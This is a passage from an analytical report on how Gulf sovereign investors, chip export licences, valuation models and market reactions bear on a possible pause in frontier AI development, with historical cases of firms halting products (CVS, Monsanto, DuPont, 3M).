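These funds usually announce that they have joined a funding round but not how much they invested. MGX's stake in Anthropic can be roughly estimated from its gain, which an MGX spokesperson put at $20 billion based on Anthropic's closing share price of $97.17 on November 19 (Varghese 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). The stake must be worth more than the gain, so MGX owned at least 1.1 percent of Anthropic if the total includes shares the company may issue later, or at least 1.6 percent if it includes only existing shares.

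MGX must also have invested much more, or much earlier, than one report suggested. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) said in February that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $1 billion invested at the $380 billion valuation of that round would have gained less than $4 billion by November 19.

Stakes of this size bring few votes. Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, in shares that carry no vote on general matters. Anthropic issues those shares mainly to business partners, so a purely financial investor such as GIC probably holds ordinary voting shares. The ordinary shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, and the founders have the rest. A fund with 2 percent of the ordinary shares would cast about 1 percent of the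 vote and could not elect a director.

Private companies can give an investor rights beyond its votes, such as regular financial reports or a seat at board meetings. OpenAI is still private, so it does not have to disclose what MGX received for co-leading its $122 billion round.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told employees in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators. The American Bazaar quotes him as writing, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

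His main reason was competition. He thought the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest, and that refusing it would make it harder for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. He also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Anthropic would negotiate narrow, purely financial deals to limit the investors' influence, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*.

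The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with Amodei's earlier view that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted it with Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first. Amodei could answer that a careful lab without money has little say over the terms on which AI arrives. But any lab could use that argument to justify taking money from almost anyone.

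QIA invested two months after the memo. MGX and QIA both joined the next two rounds, and MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public. These investments look like the financial stakes Amodei had described.

Anthropic turned out not to need Gulf money to pay its bills, because it has spent little of what it raised. Amodei could not have known that in July 2025, when the company was much smaller. His memo is still unusually direct evidence of financial pressure on a lab, because he was telling his own staff why the company would give up a position it had held a year earlier.

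### What a state buys besides a return

OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi extend well beyond shares. In May 2025, the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt, ten-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help run. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said that the campus's computing capacity was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

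The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Its partners are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centers in the United States. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI also promised to make ChatGPT available across the country and to help the government use its tools in areas such as health care, energy and education.

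The UAE wants to depend less on oil, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. To provide them, the country needs the newest American chips, which it can import only with the US government's permission.

In return for that permission, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year. Even if all of that went to American companies, it would cover at most about a fourteenth of the pledge.

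Saudi Arabia made a similar trade, pledging up to $1 trillion of investment and securing chips for Humain, an AI company that PIF backs. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that President Trump's approach to the Gulf was meant to enrich himself as well as to make American firms dominant there. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approach more favorably, as "Compute Diplomacy".

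### The licenses behind Stargate UAE

The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE* describes a preliminary agreement from May 2025 under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth of them would go to G42. The exports still need licenses, so the US government decides when the chips can leave.

The first licenses, in October 2025, included no chips for G42. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that the UAE had to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips, and that later licenses would depend partly on how that investment went. On November 19, 2025, Washington allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on strict security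 and reporting requirements.

The chips in that license would not fill even the first phase of Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the first 200 megawatts will have the computing power of 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. If one GB300 does the work of about two and a half H100s, the first phase needs about 100,000 GB300s, nearly three times the number in G42's license. Oracle might supply some of them from the Americans' share.

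Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, with eight times as much computing power. At 100,000 chips a year, G42 would take about eight years to provide that much, if all the chips were GB300s. To meet the date, the project needs more powerful chips, a large part of the Americans' share, or both. Epoch AI expected the first phase to be running by December 2026, but that forecast is also uncertain because its latest satellite image is a year old.

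Washington can therefore slow the campus by approving fewer chips, whatever OpenAI and G42 want. If the leading labs agreed to an industry-wide pause with American support, Washington could apply it in Abu Dhabi through the licenses it already requires. This would not affect chips that had already arrived. The UAE would also have strong grounds to complain, since it changed its foreign policy and promised enormous investments to get the chips.

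### War and the money left to invest

War between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In an April video, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

By September, the UAE was planning to spread the rest of the campus over several sites, according to The Straits Times. Officials were also considering air defenses and underground buildings. The first phase was going ahead with some protective changes, and G42 said the project was on track. The extra protection will probably make each unit of computing power more expensive, though nobody has published an estimate.

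The war's effect on the funds' finances is harder to see. A war in the Gulf can raise the price of oil while making it harder to ship, so a fund's income could rise or fall. In late May, Wallstreetcn reported that an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund had sold billions of dollars of American shares, and said in its headline that even the backers were short of money. But a fund may also sell shares to buy investments it prefers. Two weeks later, the same site reported that the Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds were putting billions into SpaceX's public offering.

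MGX had joined Anthropic's May round and was also raising money from outside investors. Its first fund closed with $49 billion, $4 billion more than it had sought. 卜 notes in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* that Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale. MGX had planned to raise money this way from the start, so the fundraising need not be a sign of distress.

The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported in September that Humain also wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centers. On this evidence, the war made Gulf computing projects riskier and more complicated but did not stop Gulf funds from buying shares in labs.

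### What a state owner might do in a pause

OpenAI could benefit most from a patient state investor because it would need new money during a long pause. If it held spending at this year's level, it would burn about $40 billion in a year-long pause, roughly 7 percent of the more than $580 billion that QIA manages. QIA could afford that, but few funds would risk so much on one company that had just stopped improving its product. MGX's usual budget of up to $10 billion a year would cover three months of OpenAI's cash burn.

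MGX may also be less patient than a traditional sovereign fund, because pension funds and other outsiders have put money into it and will expect a profit. GIC calls its method a "lifecycle investment approach", meaning that it keeps investing in a company as it grows. Such an investor might tolerate a year of slow growth, but GIC has not promised to.

A state with a half-built campus has more reason to object to a pause. But if only training paused, OpenAI could still use the data centers to run its existing models for customers, which would limit the harm to the UAE. The UAE's greater risk is that slower progress would weaken demand for the four gigawatts planned after Stargate UAE. It would also lose if Washington used the pause as a reason to withhold chips.

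A state investor would not need voting rights to influence a lab. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in early November 2026, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining its new financing round. A company that is struggling to fill a round has good reason to keep its projects in Abu Dhabi on schedule, even if nobody there asks it to. Anthropic can more easily refuse requests from state investors because it has enough cash to last for years.

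MGX could also respond to a pause by backing another lab. Suppose it owned 1 percent of each of two labs, and a pause at the first moved $300 billion of expected future profits to the second. MGX would lose $3 billion on one stake and gain $3 billion on the other. It would have little reason to stop the first lab from pausing, but good reason to put its next investment into the second. One of the paused lab's own shareholders would then be giving its rival more money to compete with it.

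All of this is inferred from the funds' interests. The published accounts of these deals describe governments buying shares and building data centers, but none describes a fund telling a lab to go faster or slower. With stakes of a percent or two, many funds may stay passive.

Sheikh Tahnoon's positions show why a company's restraint is hard to separate from a state's. He advises the UAE on national security, chairs a shareholder in three competing labs, and controls the company that is building OpenAI's campus and probably owns its chips. If he urged OpenAI to keep training, he could be speaking as an investor, a business partner or a government official, and OpenAI might not know which. An agreement among the labs to slow down would be much easier to keep if the UAE supported it.

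### What foreign-investment review can see

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. It can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. A 2018 law extended its reviews beyond takeovers to smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, if the stake gives the investor a seat or an observer on the board, access to technical information that is not public, or a role in decisions about the technology.

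A fund that buys a few percent of a lab without any of those rights generally falls outside the review. Amodei said in 2025 that he would seek deals of this kind. The limits that protect a lab from its investor therefore also make the government less likely to examine the investment.

CFIUS is also poorly placed to judge informal influence. It can review a contract that gives a fund a board seat, but a lab's hope of getting more money from that fund next year may not appear in any contract. CFIUS also doesn't approve the data centers that G42 builds in Abu Dhabi; the Commerce Department controls the chips for those. Neither CFIUS review nor the chip controls were designed to assess whether a foreign owner would make a lab less willing to slow down.

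The committee keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders generally can't tell whether it has examined a particular stake. They will learn a little more from Anthropic's listing, because large investment managers must report their holdings of American-listed shares every quarter. The first reports to include Anthropic are due in February 2027.

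## How investors would price a pause by one lab and a pause by all

An investor with stakes in several labs, such as MGX, may lose little if one of them pauses, but a pause by all of them would delay all their profits. An investor in only one lab has more to lose if that lab pauses alone, because a rival may take the profits that a pause by all the labs would only delay.

### A year's pause, alone or together

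The valuation model V = B + pP can estimate how much each kind of pause would change a lab's valuation. The example lab's $1.25 trillion valuation (V) consists of a $350 billion business (B) and a 15 percent chance (p) of a $6 trillion prize (P).

A unilateral pause lowers p. In the earlier example, a fall in p from 15 percent to 10 percent reduced the lab's valuation by $300 billion, or 24 percent. A one-year pause would cause a loss that large if the lab's rivals were, on average, about two and a half years from winning.

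An industry-wide pause leaves p where it was, provided that all the labs stop together and restart from where they left off. The lab still has a 15 percent chance of winning, but investors pay less today for profits that arrive later. If they discount those profits at a yearly rate of r, a pause of T years changes the valuation to:

V = B + pP × e^(−rT)

At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of the $900 billion bet on leading to about $775 billion. That loss of $125 billion is 10 percent of the lab's valuation, before counting any savings on computing. The 15 percent rate is a guess. Rolfes assumed 12 percent for Anthropic as a whole, but the bet on leading is the riskiest part of the price, so investors probably want a higher return on it. At 12 percent, the loss would be $102 billion.

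In this example, pausing alone costs a lab more than twice as much as pausing together. The real gap may be wider, because the $300 billion loss is for a lone lab that would still collect any prize on the original date. If its prize also came a year later, it would lose $384 billion, or 31 percent.

The difference in cost between pausing alone and pausing together depends mostly on how close rivals are to success. With rivals five years away on average, pausing alone for a year cost the example lab $163 billion, not much more than a year's pause by everyone. With rivals one year away, it cost $569 billion. A lab that expects far more capable AI soon therefore has the strongest reason to insist that the others pause too.

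The difference between pausing alone and pausing together is smaller for a lab's cash than for its valuation. A lab that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals with better models, but it can rent its idle chips to those still training. If every lab paused, customers would have little reason to leave, but all the labs would be trying to rent out chips at once, and rental prices would fall. In the earlier cash example, a lab that lost customers but resold half its capacity used $30.8 billion in a year, only about $10 billion more than one that kept its customers and resold nothing.

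### Payoffs for two labs

Suppose there are two labs, each identical to the one in the example. Suppose also that if one pauses alone for a year, the five percentage points it loses all go to the other, and that if both pause, every other lab does too. Each cell in the table gives the lab's valuation first and its rival's second.

| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab races** | $1,250bn / $1,250bn | $1,550bn / $950bn |
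| **Lab pauses** | $950bn / $1,550bn | $1,125bn / $1,125bn |

As in a prisoner's dilemma, the lab is worth more if it races, whatever the rival does. If the rival races, the lab is worth $1,250 billion if it races too and $950 billion if it pauses. If the rival pauses, the lab is worth $1,550 billion if it races and $1,125 billion if it pauses too. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would both prefer to stop together, whereas here each lab is worth $125 billion less if both pause than if both race. Game theorists call this kind of game a deadlock. Shareholders who cared only about the share price would not want a pause agreement even if they trusted every rival to keep it.

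People who describe the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma usually count something besides money. Axios, for instance, weighed the safety of slowing down together against the risk of "commercial, strategic and technological defeat" for anyone who slows alone. For shareholders, the deadlock would become a prisoner's dilemma only if stopping together brought each lab a benefit worth more than $125 billion.

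Savings on computing would not be enough, since even Anthropic's entire compute bill for a year is only $69.8 billion.

A lower risk of disaster could be enough to make a pause worthwhile for investors. Suppose that if two labs race for a year, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out the value of both, such as a cyberattack by AI agents so damaging that governments shut the labs down. If only one lab races, the chance is 10 percent, and if both pause, it is zero. The zero overstates the benefit of a pause, because some of the danger would return when training resumed.

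| What happens | Lab's value, no disaster risk | Lab's value, 20% risk if both race |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival pauses | $1,550bn | $1,395bn |
| Both pause | $1,125bn | $1,125bn |
| Both race | $1,250bn | $1,000bn |
| It pauses while the rival races | $950bn | $855bn |

The right-hand column is a true prisoner's dilemma. Each lab still does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be worth $125 billion more if they stopped together than if they both raced.

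The pattern holds only when the risk from both labs racing is between about 10 and 39 percent. Below that range, shareholders do better when both race. Above it, a lab does better to pause even if its rival carries on. Even at a 20 percent risk, a lab does better to pause if pausing alone would lose it less than about $139 billion, which is the loss when p falls by 2.3 percentage points instead of five. A lab with a long lead, or one that needed to pause for only a few months, could lose less than that.

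A single year's pause would have to remove a great deal of risk to reach even the 10 percent threshold. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was for the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade. Share prices are also a poor measure of a danger that large, since an investor who sold in time would have nowhere safe to put the money. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that most of the people who bear the risks are not parties to any of the transactions. A pause could therefore make society much better off even if shareholders had good financial reasons to oppose it.

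Investors who have stakes in several labs, as MGX and Amazon do, would price a pause differently. Without the disaster risk, an owner of both example labs loses nothing if one pauses and $250 billion if both do. With the 20 percent risk, the owner gains about $250 billion if either lab pauses, and no more if both do. Such an investor who took the danger seriously could reasonably ask one lab to slow down without waiting for an agreement.

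### The market on September 14, 2026

Dario Amodei published his call to slow frontier AI development on Saturday, September 12, and Altman and Musk endorsed it over the weekend. Stock markets could first react on Monday, starting in Asia. SK Hynix and Samsung, the South Korean memory-chip makers, closed down more than 6 percent and more than 4 percent respectively, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Shares in SoftBank, which has put more than $60 billion into OpenAI, fell more than 10 percent (Associated Press' *Asian are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (2026)).

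In the United States, the S&P 500 fell by only 0.48 percent, but individual technology shares rose or fell sharply. The closing figures below come from Eastmoney's *全球市场* (2026), except for Broadcom's, which comes from 정's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (2026).

| Business | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia −3.4%, AMD −4.4%, Broadcom −4.8%, Intel −5.6% |
| Philadelphia index of chip shares | −5.9% |
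| Optical parts for data centers | Corning −13.7%, Coherent −12.7% |
| Large firms that build data centers for their own use and for customers | Alphabet +3.2%, Meta +2.7%, Microsoft +2.0%, Amazon −1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | CrowdStrike +13.9%, Palo Alto Networks +13.1% |

A fund of software and cybersecurity shares beat a fund of chip shares by 10.7 percentage points, the widest one-day gap on record between the two (정 (2026), in *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑*).

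In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the split. Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' spending, so it needs them to keep building. If progress slows, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop adding data centers and collect the returns on those they already have. Amazon did something similar with its warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, similarly told Xinhua that slower growth in AI spending might hurt companies' earnings but would probably improve their free cash flow, which would support their share prices.

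In the model's terms, Alphabet and Meta have a very large B from advertising, so a delay to the prize removes only a small part of their value. They can also cut a lot of spending. The independent labs would save less because they buy so much of their computing under long contracts. For example, Google and Amazon could stop building and still collect Anthropic's minimum payments.

The analyst Dan Ives gave another reason some firms might gain, which is that Meta and other developers could catch up while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Zuckerberg had refused to join the slowdown, so only some developers would be slowing down. But chip shares would probably have fallen much less if investors had expected the other developers to keep buying at full speed. The breadth of the fall, from memory chips to optical parts, fits Luria's account better. Neither account explains why shares in Amazon,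 which spends heavily on data centers, still fell.

### How much one day can tell

Other news could also have moved prices that Monday. Saudi Arabia had shut an important oil pipeline, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5 percent for the first time since October 2023. Traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at 88 percent (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026)). Bank of America fell 5.1 percent, which probably had little to do with the pace of AI research. But such news moves the whole market, and the chip index fell about 5.4 percentage points more than the S&P 500.

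The essay also gave investors information beyond a lab's wish to slow down. It described AI agents that might soon be able to take over the internet, which is reason enough to buy shares in a cybersecurity firm whatever the labs do next. And it reported that AI was speeding up its own development, which should make the eventual payoff look bigger or nearer.

No lab had paused. Altman wrote that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", and no company announced a change to its plans (Tiarsmith's *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (2026)). Luria doubted the slowdown was real: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." Timothy Arcuri of UBS called the debate a considerable new risk for chipmakers but did not expect a massive slowdown, because the leading labs had just committed to large new infrastructure projects (APA's *US-Börsen schließen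 mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026)).

We therefore cannot infer from the size of the fall how much investors thought a pause would cost. If a binding year-long pause would take 40 percent off chip shares, an extra fall of 5.4 points is consistent with investors seeing about a one in seven chance of such a pause. It is equally consistent with investors being certain of a mild slowdown that would take 5 percent off those shares.

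Much of the movement did not last. The chip index gained 3.1 percent on Thursday, according to 界面新闻's *美股收盘* (2026), and 2.8 percent on Friday, together about as much as it had lost on Monday. Meta fell 2.4 percent on Friday, and the Nasdaq Composite finished the week 0.7 percent higher (钛媒体, *美股收评*, 2026). Investors seem to have treated a limit on building data centers as a more serious threat. On November 5, two days after US voters rejected data centers in the midterm elections, shares in the companies that supply them fell sharply, which Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026) described as a bet that the building boom would end early. Investors were also worried about financing by then, so the two days are not cleanly comparable.

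The largest gap in the evidence is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed in September. SoftBank's share price is the nearest thing to a public price for OpenAI, since SoftBank owns about 13 percent of the company (EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026)). But SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, which fell 9.7 percent in New York that day. The delay to OpenAI's listing also meant that SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell its OpenAI shares easily. SoftBank's 10 percent fall therefore reflects Arm's drop and the listing delay as well as any change in how investors valued OpenAI.

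The rise in Anthropic's shares after its November training delay does not show how investors would price a pause, because the delay lasted only six weeks. In the model, an industry-wide pause of that length would cost the example lab about $15 billion, or 1 percent of its valuation, and other news could hide a change that small in the share price.

### What an agreement is worth if someone may break it

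Every figure so far for an industry-wide pause assumes that all the labs keep to it. Let q be the chance that they do. If a rival keeps training in secret, the honest lab ends up in the same position as a lab that paused alone, so its expected loss is:

q × $125 billion + (1 − q) × $300 billion

With an even chance of cheating, the loss is about $213 billion, or 17 percent of the valuation. If we include the 20 percent disaster risk from before, joining the pause beats racing only if the agreement has a better than 54 percent chance of holding. Investors who think the chance is lower would want their lab to refuse, even though they would welcome a pause that everyone observed.

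Investors have some reason to doubt that every lab would pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks none of the labs could be confident the others would follow. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation, consistent with the deadlock table, is that the labs did not want to stop even if the others did.

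Chinese labs make the problem harder because they may never agree to a pause. In a CBS interview the day after his essay appeared, Amodei raised the possibility that American companies would slow down and China would not. President Trump played down the dangers that Sunday and said the United States had to keep its lead (凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026)). The same weekend, the Chinese lab Z.AI raised $5 billion.

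If American labs paused for a year while Chinese labs continued, each American lab would lose a year and some of its chance of winning the prize. If Chinese labs needed ten more years on average to win it, the example lab would lose $199 billion, or 16 percent of its valuation, compared with $125 billion if Chinese labs paused too. If Chinese labs needed only five years on average, the example lab would lose $266 billion, nearly as much as in the original example, where it paused alone.

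Felstead describes a narrower arrangement proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses and the other labs stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. Investors in a careful lab would then face the risk that a careless rival's failed test halts their own company, though probably for much less than a year. Any binding agreement would also have to comply with antitrust law, which treats agreements between competitors to limit output as suspect.

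Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as making most steps to pace AI development depend on the whole industry taking part, as its June statement had. The company would let in outside evaluators even if other labs did not, and it kept the option of stopping alone if its safeguards were not enough for the risks of its models.

A promise to pause only if every other lab does costs shareholders little. If investors think there is a 5 percent chance that all the labs will agree to pause for a year, the promise reduces the example lab's valuation by about $6 billion, or 0.5 percent. That may be one reason buyers of Anthropic's shares were so relaxed about its promise. A lab that truly wanted an industry-wide pause and feared losing its place would promise the same thing, so the low cost doesn't make the promise insincere.

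Verification would make such a promise more likely to take effect, because it limits what a lab can lose by pausing first. In the example, a lab that stops for a year while a rival secretly trains loses $300 billion. If it discovers the cheating after a month and resumes training, it loses about $30 billion. Amodei proposed in September that evaluators work inside each lab. They might notice a forbidden training run within weeks, but only at labs that had let them in.

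## Companies that stopped a product by choice and why they could afford to

AI labs have so far paused only for weeks, so the best evidence on longer halts comes from other industries. Several large companies stopped selling or developing a product before the law required it, some while competitors carried on. How much they gave up varied widely, and most were also under pressure from a regulator, a lawsuit or a weak market.

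### CVS and cigarettes

CVS, the largest American drugstore chain by sales, stopped selling tobacco in September 2014. This is the most voluntary of the cases. No national ban was coming, and competitors such as Walgreens kept their tobacco profits, as Medical Xpress' *US pharmacy giant CVS ends tobacco sales* (2014) reported. CVS's chief medical officer said selling tobacco in a pharmacy conflicted with the purpose of health care.

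CVS Health's *2014 Annual Report to Stockholders* puts the sales lost by dropping tobacco at about $2 billion a year, or about 1.4 percent of the company's $139 billion in revenue. Tobacco itself made up $1.5 billion of that, and the rest was other goods those shoppers would have bought on the same visit. CVS expected its profit to fall by about 17 cents a share each year, nearly 4 percent of its adjusted earnings of $4.49 a share.

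The company could absorb that. It told investors that the exit would not change its 2014 profit guidance or its five-year projections, according to Chain Store Age. But sales outside the pharmacy counter fell by 4 percent at comparable stores, and Drug Store News reported that tobacco and the purchases that went with it accounted for about 3.5 percentage points of the drop.

CVS also expected that ending tobacco sales would make it a more attractive partner for the insurers, employers and governments whose drug benefits it managed, a business that brought in $88 billion of its revenue. That business won $3.6 billion of net new work for 2015, though CVS did not say how much of it was related to the tobacco decision. CVS shares returned 36.6 percent in 2014, against 13.7 percent for the S&P 500. Too much else was going well at the company to credit the decision for that return, but investors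 clearly did not punish CVS much for it.

### Halts that gave up very little

In May 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved Roundup Ready wheat, which it had genetically modified to survive the company's own weedkiller. It had worked on the wheat since 1997 and had never sold any. Monsanto said in its announcement, carried by SeedQuest, that its spending on wheat that year was less than $5 million, under 1 percent of its research budget.

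Customers had objected. The Canadian Wheat Board, which lobbied against the product, warned in a statement carried by SeedQuest that no system existed to keep modified wheat apart from ordinary wheat to a standard buyers would accept. But Carl Casale, a Monsanto executive, said economic opportunity was the main reason for stopping, according to the farm-policy group IATP. Farmers were planting less spring wheat, down 25 percent since 1997 according to a press report reposted by CropChoice. Monsanto moved the money to corn, cotton and oilseeds. It said it might bring the wheat back in four to eight years, but it never did.

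Three technology companies stopped or restricted their facial recognition products within a few days of each other in June 2020, during protests against police brutality. IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition (Meyer (2020), *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Amazon then barred the police from using its Rekognition software for one year (EPIC (2020), *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance*). Microsoft's halt was to last until the country had a law on facial recognition, according to Smart Cities Dive.

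Microsoft said it wasn't selling facial recognition technology to American police departments at the time, so by its own account it gave up no existing sales (Asians in Tech's *Major players pull out of selling facial recognition technology* (2020)). AI Business pointed out gaps in the other two pledges. IBM would not say whether it might still do custom work for governments, and Amazon's promise covered "police" but perhaps not federal agencies such as the FBI, to which it had pitched Rekognition.

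When Amazon halted police use of Rekognition, it took a small loss in the hope that a law would soon cover its competitors too. The company hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", as Fortune (2020) reported. Congress passed no such law that year, and Amazon extended the halt in 2021. Owners do not always push a company to go faster, and some of the pressure for the halt had come from investors. Shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition two weeks before the announcement, and a policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now credited investors along with civil society groups (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*).

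### DuPont waited for rules that would bind its rivals

Refrigerators and air conditioners used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants, and aerosol cans used them as propellants. In 1974 two chemists proposed that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. In 1988 it announced that it would stop.

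*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes much of the delay to money. In the 1970s American consumer companies abandoned CFC aerosols, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and federal restrictions followed. European producers kept supplying their own aerosol makers. Because of the restrictions, American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market and were left with too many factories, so they could not raise prices faster than inflation for more than a decade.

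By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements for CFCs, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. Customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs. In the early 1980s new studies made the threat look smaller, and the Reagan administration had little interest in regulating. DuPont therefore stopped funding the research, even though it had promised to stop making CFCs if necessary and would need replacements to do so.

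In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, DuPont's staff calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. They also expected strict American rules, which might again have left European competitors free to keep making CFCs. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits.

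By the time DuPont supported limits on CFCs, it had a commercial reason to want them. The replacements would sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and only a few large companies could make them. CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so buyers would hardly notice the increase. Limits on every producer would therefore make a barely profitable business more profitable.

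The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont still resisted going further. On March 4, 1988, its chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont said it would end CFC production altogether.

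DuPont at first gave no timetable for ending CFC production (Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*). In 1990 governments agreed to a full phase-out by 2000, and DuPont later brought its own end date forward to 1996 (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991). A DuPont official testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision to stop. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that management had made the commercial choice two years earlier.

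DuPont's halt was voluntary only in that it went further and faster than the treaty then required. It was also cheap for a company of DuPont's size. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the whole CFC market at $2.7 billion a year. DuPont's total sales exceeded $30 billion, so if it had about a quarter of that market, CFCs brought in roughly 2 percent of its sales. The replacements then earned less than DuPont had hoped, because electronics makers switched to water-based cleaning, and Congress taxed part of the gain and restricted some of the new chemicals.

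### 3M stopped first and paid anyway

In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA, two chemicals used in Scotchgard fabric protector, food packaging and firefighting foam. Both are PFAS, often called forever chemicals because they hardly break down. The products made up about 2 percent of 3M's nearly $16 billion in sales, 1,500 of its 71,000 employees worked on them, and 3M expected a one-time charge of about $200 million (3M (2000)).

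3M described the decision as responsible environmental management and maintained that its products were safe. But the Environmental Protection Agency had been negotiating with 3M over the company's own data, which showed that the chemicals built up in people and animals and could pose a long-term risk, according to EHS Today's *3M To Phase Out Chemicals Used in Scotchgard Line*.

3M's shares rose by about 5 percent on the day of the announcement, to $90.06 (edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*). In the same press release, 3M told investors to expect higher earnings in 2001 than analysts were forecasting, so the rise may not have been a reward for restraint.

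Other companies took over production. DuPont began making PFOA at a plant in North Carolina in 2002, according to the PFAS Project. Chinese producers expanded their output of PFOS. *Spatiotemporal Trend of PFAS in Estuarine Sediments* reports that PFOS in one sediment core peaked around 2013, and that China did not ban the chemical completely until 2024. According to ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*, 3M itself moved to related PFAS with shorter carbon chains.

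The halt also failed to protect 3M from lawsuits, and Fortune (2022) reported that it set off some 2,000 of them. 3M says in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 that it will pay American water suppliers between $10.5 billion and $12.5 billion by 2036. That equals 33 to 39 years of sales of the products it dropped in 2000, although the settlement covers other PFAS as well. 3M would have had less pollution to pay for if it had stopped earlier, because the halt could do nothing about what it had already sold. The announcement may also have alerted people who had grounds to sue.

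3M said in 2022 that it would stop the rest of its PFAS manufacturing, which then brought in about $1.3 billion a year, and it did so by the end of 2025. But thousands of its products still contain PFAS, according to ChemSec's *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026). 3M's earlier halt lasted for the chemicals it named, but it didn't keep them off the market, and 3M still had to make a second, larger exit.

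### How share prices respond to recalls and withdrawals

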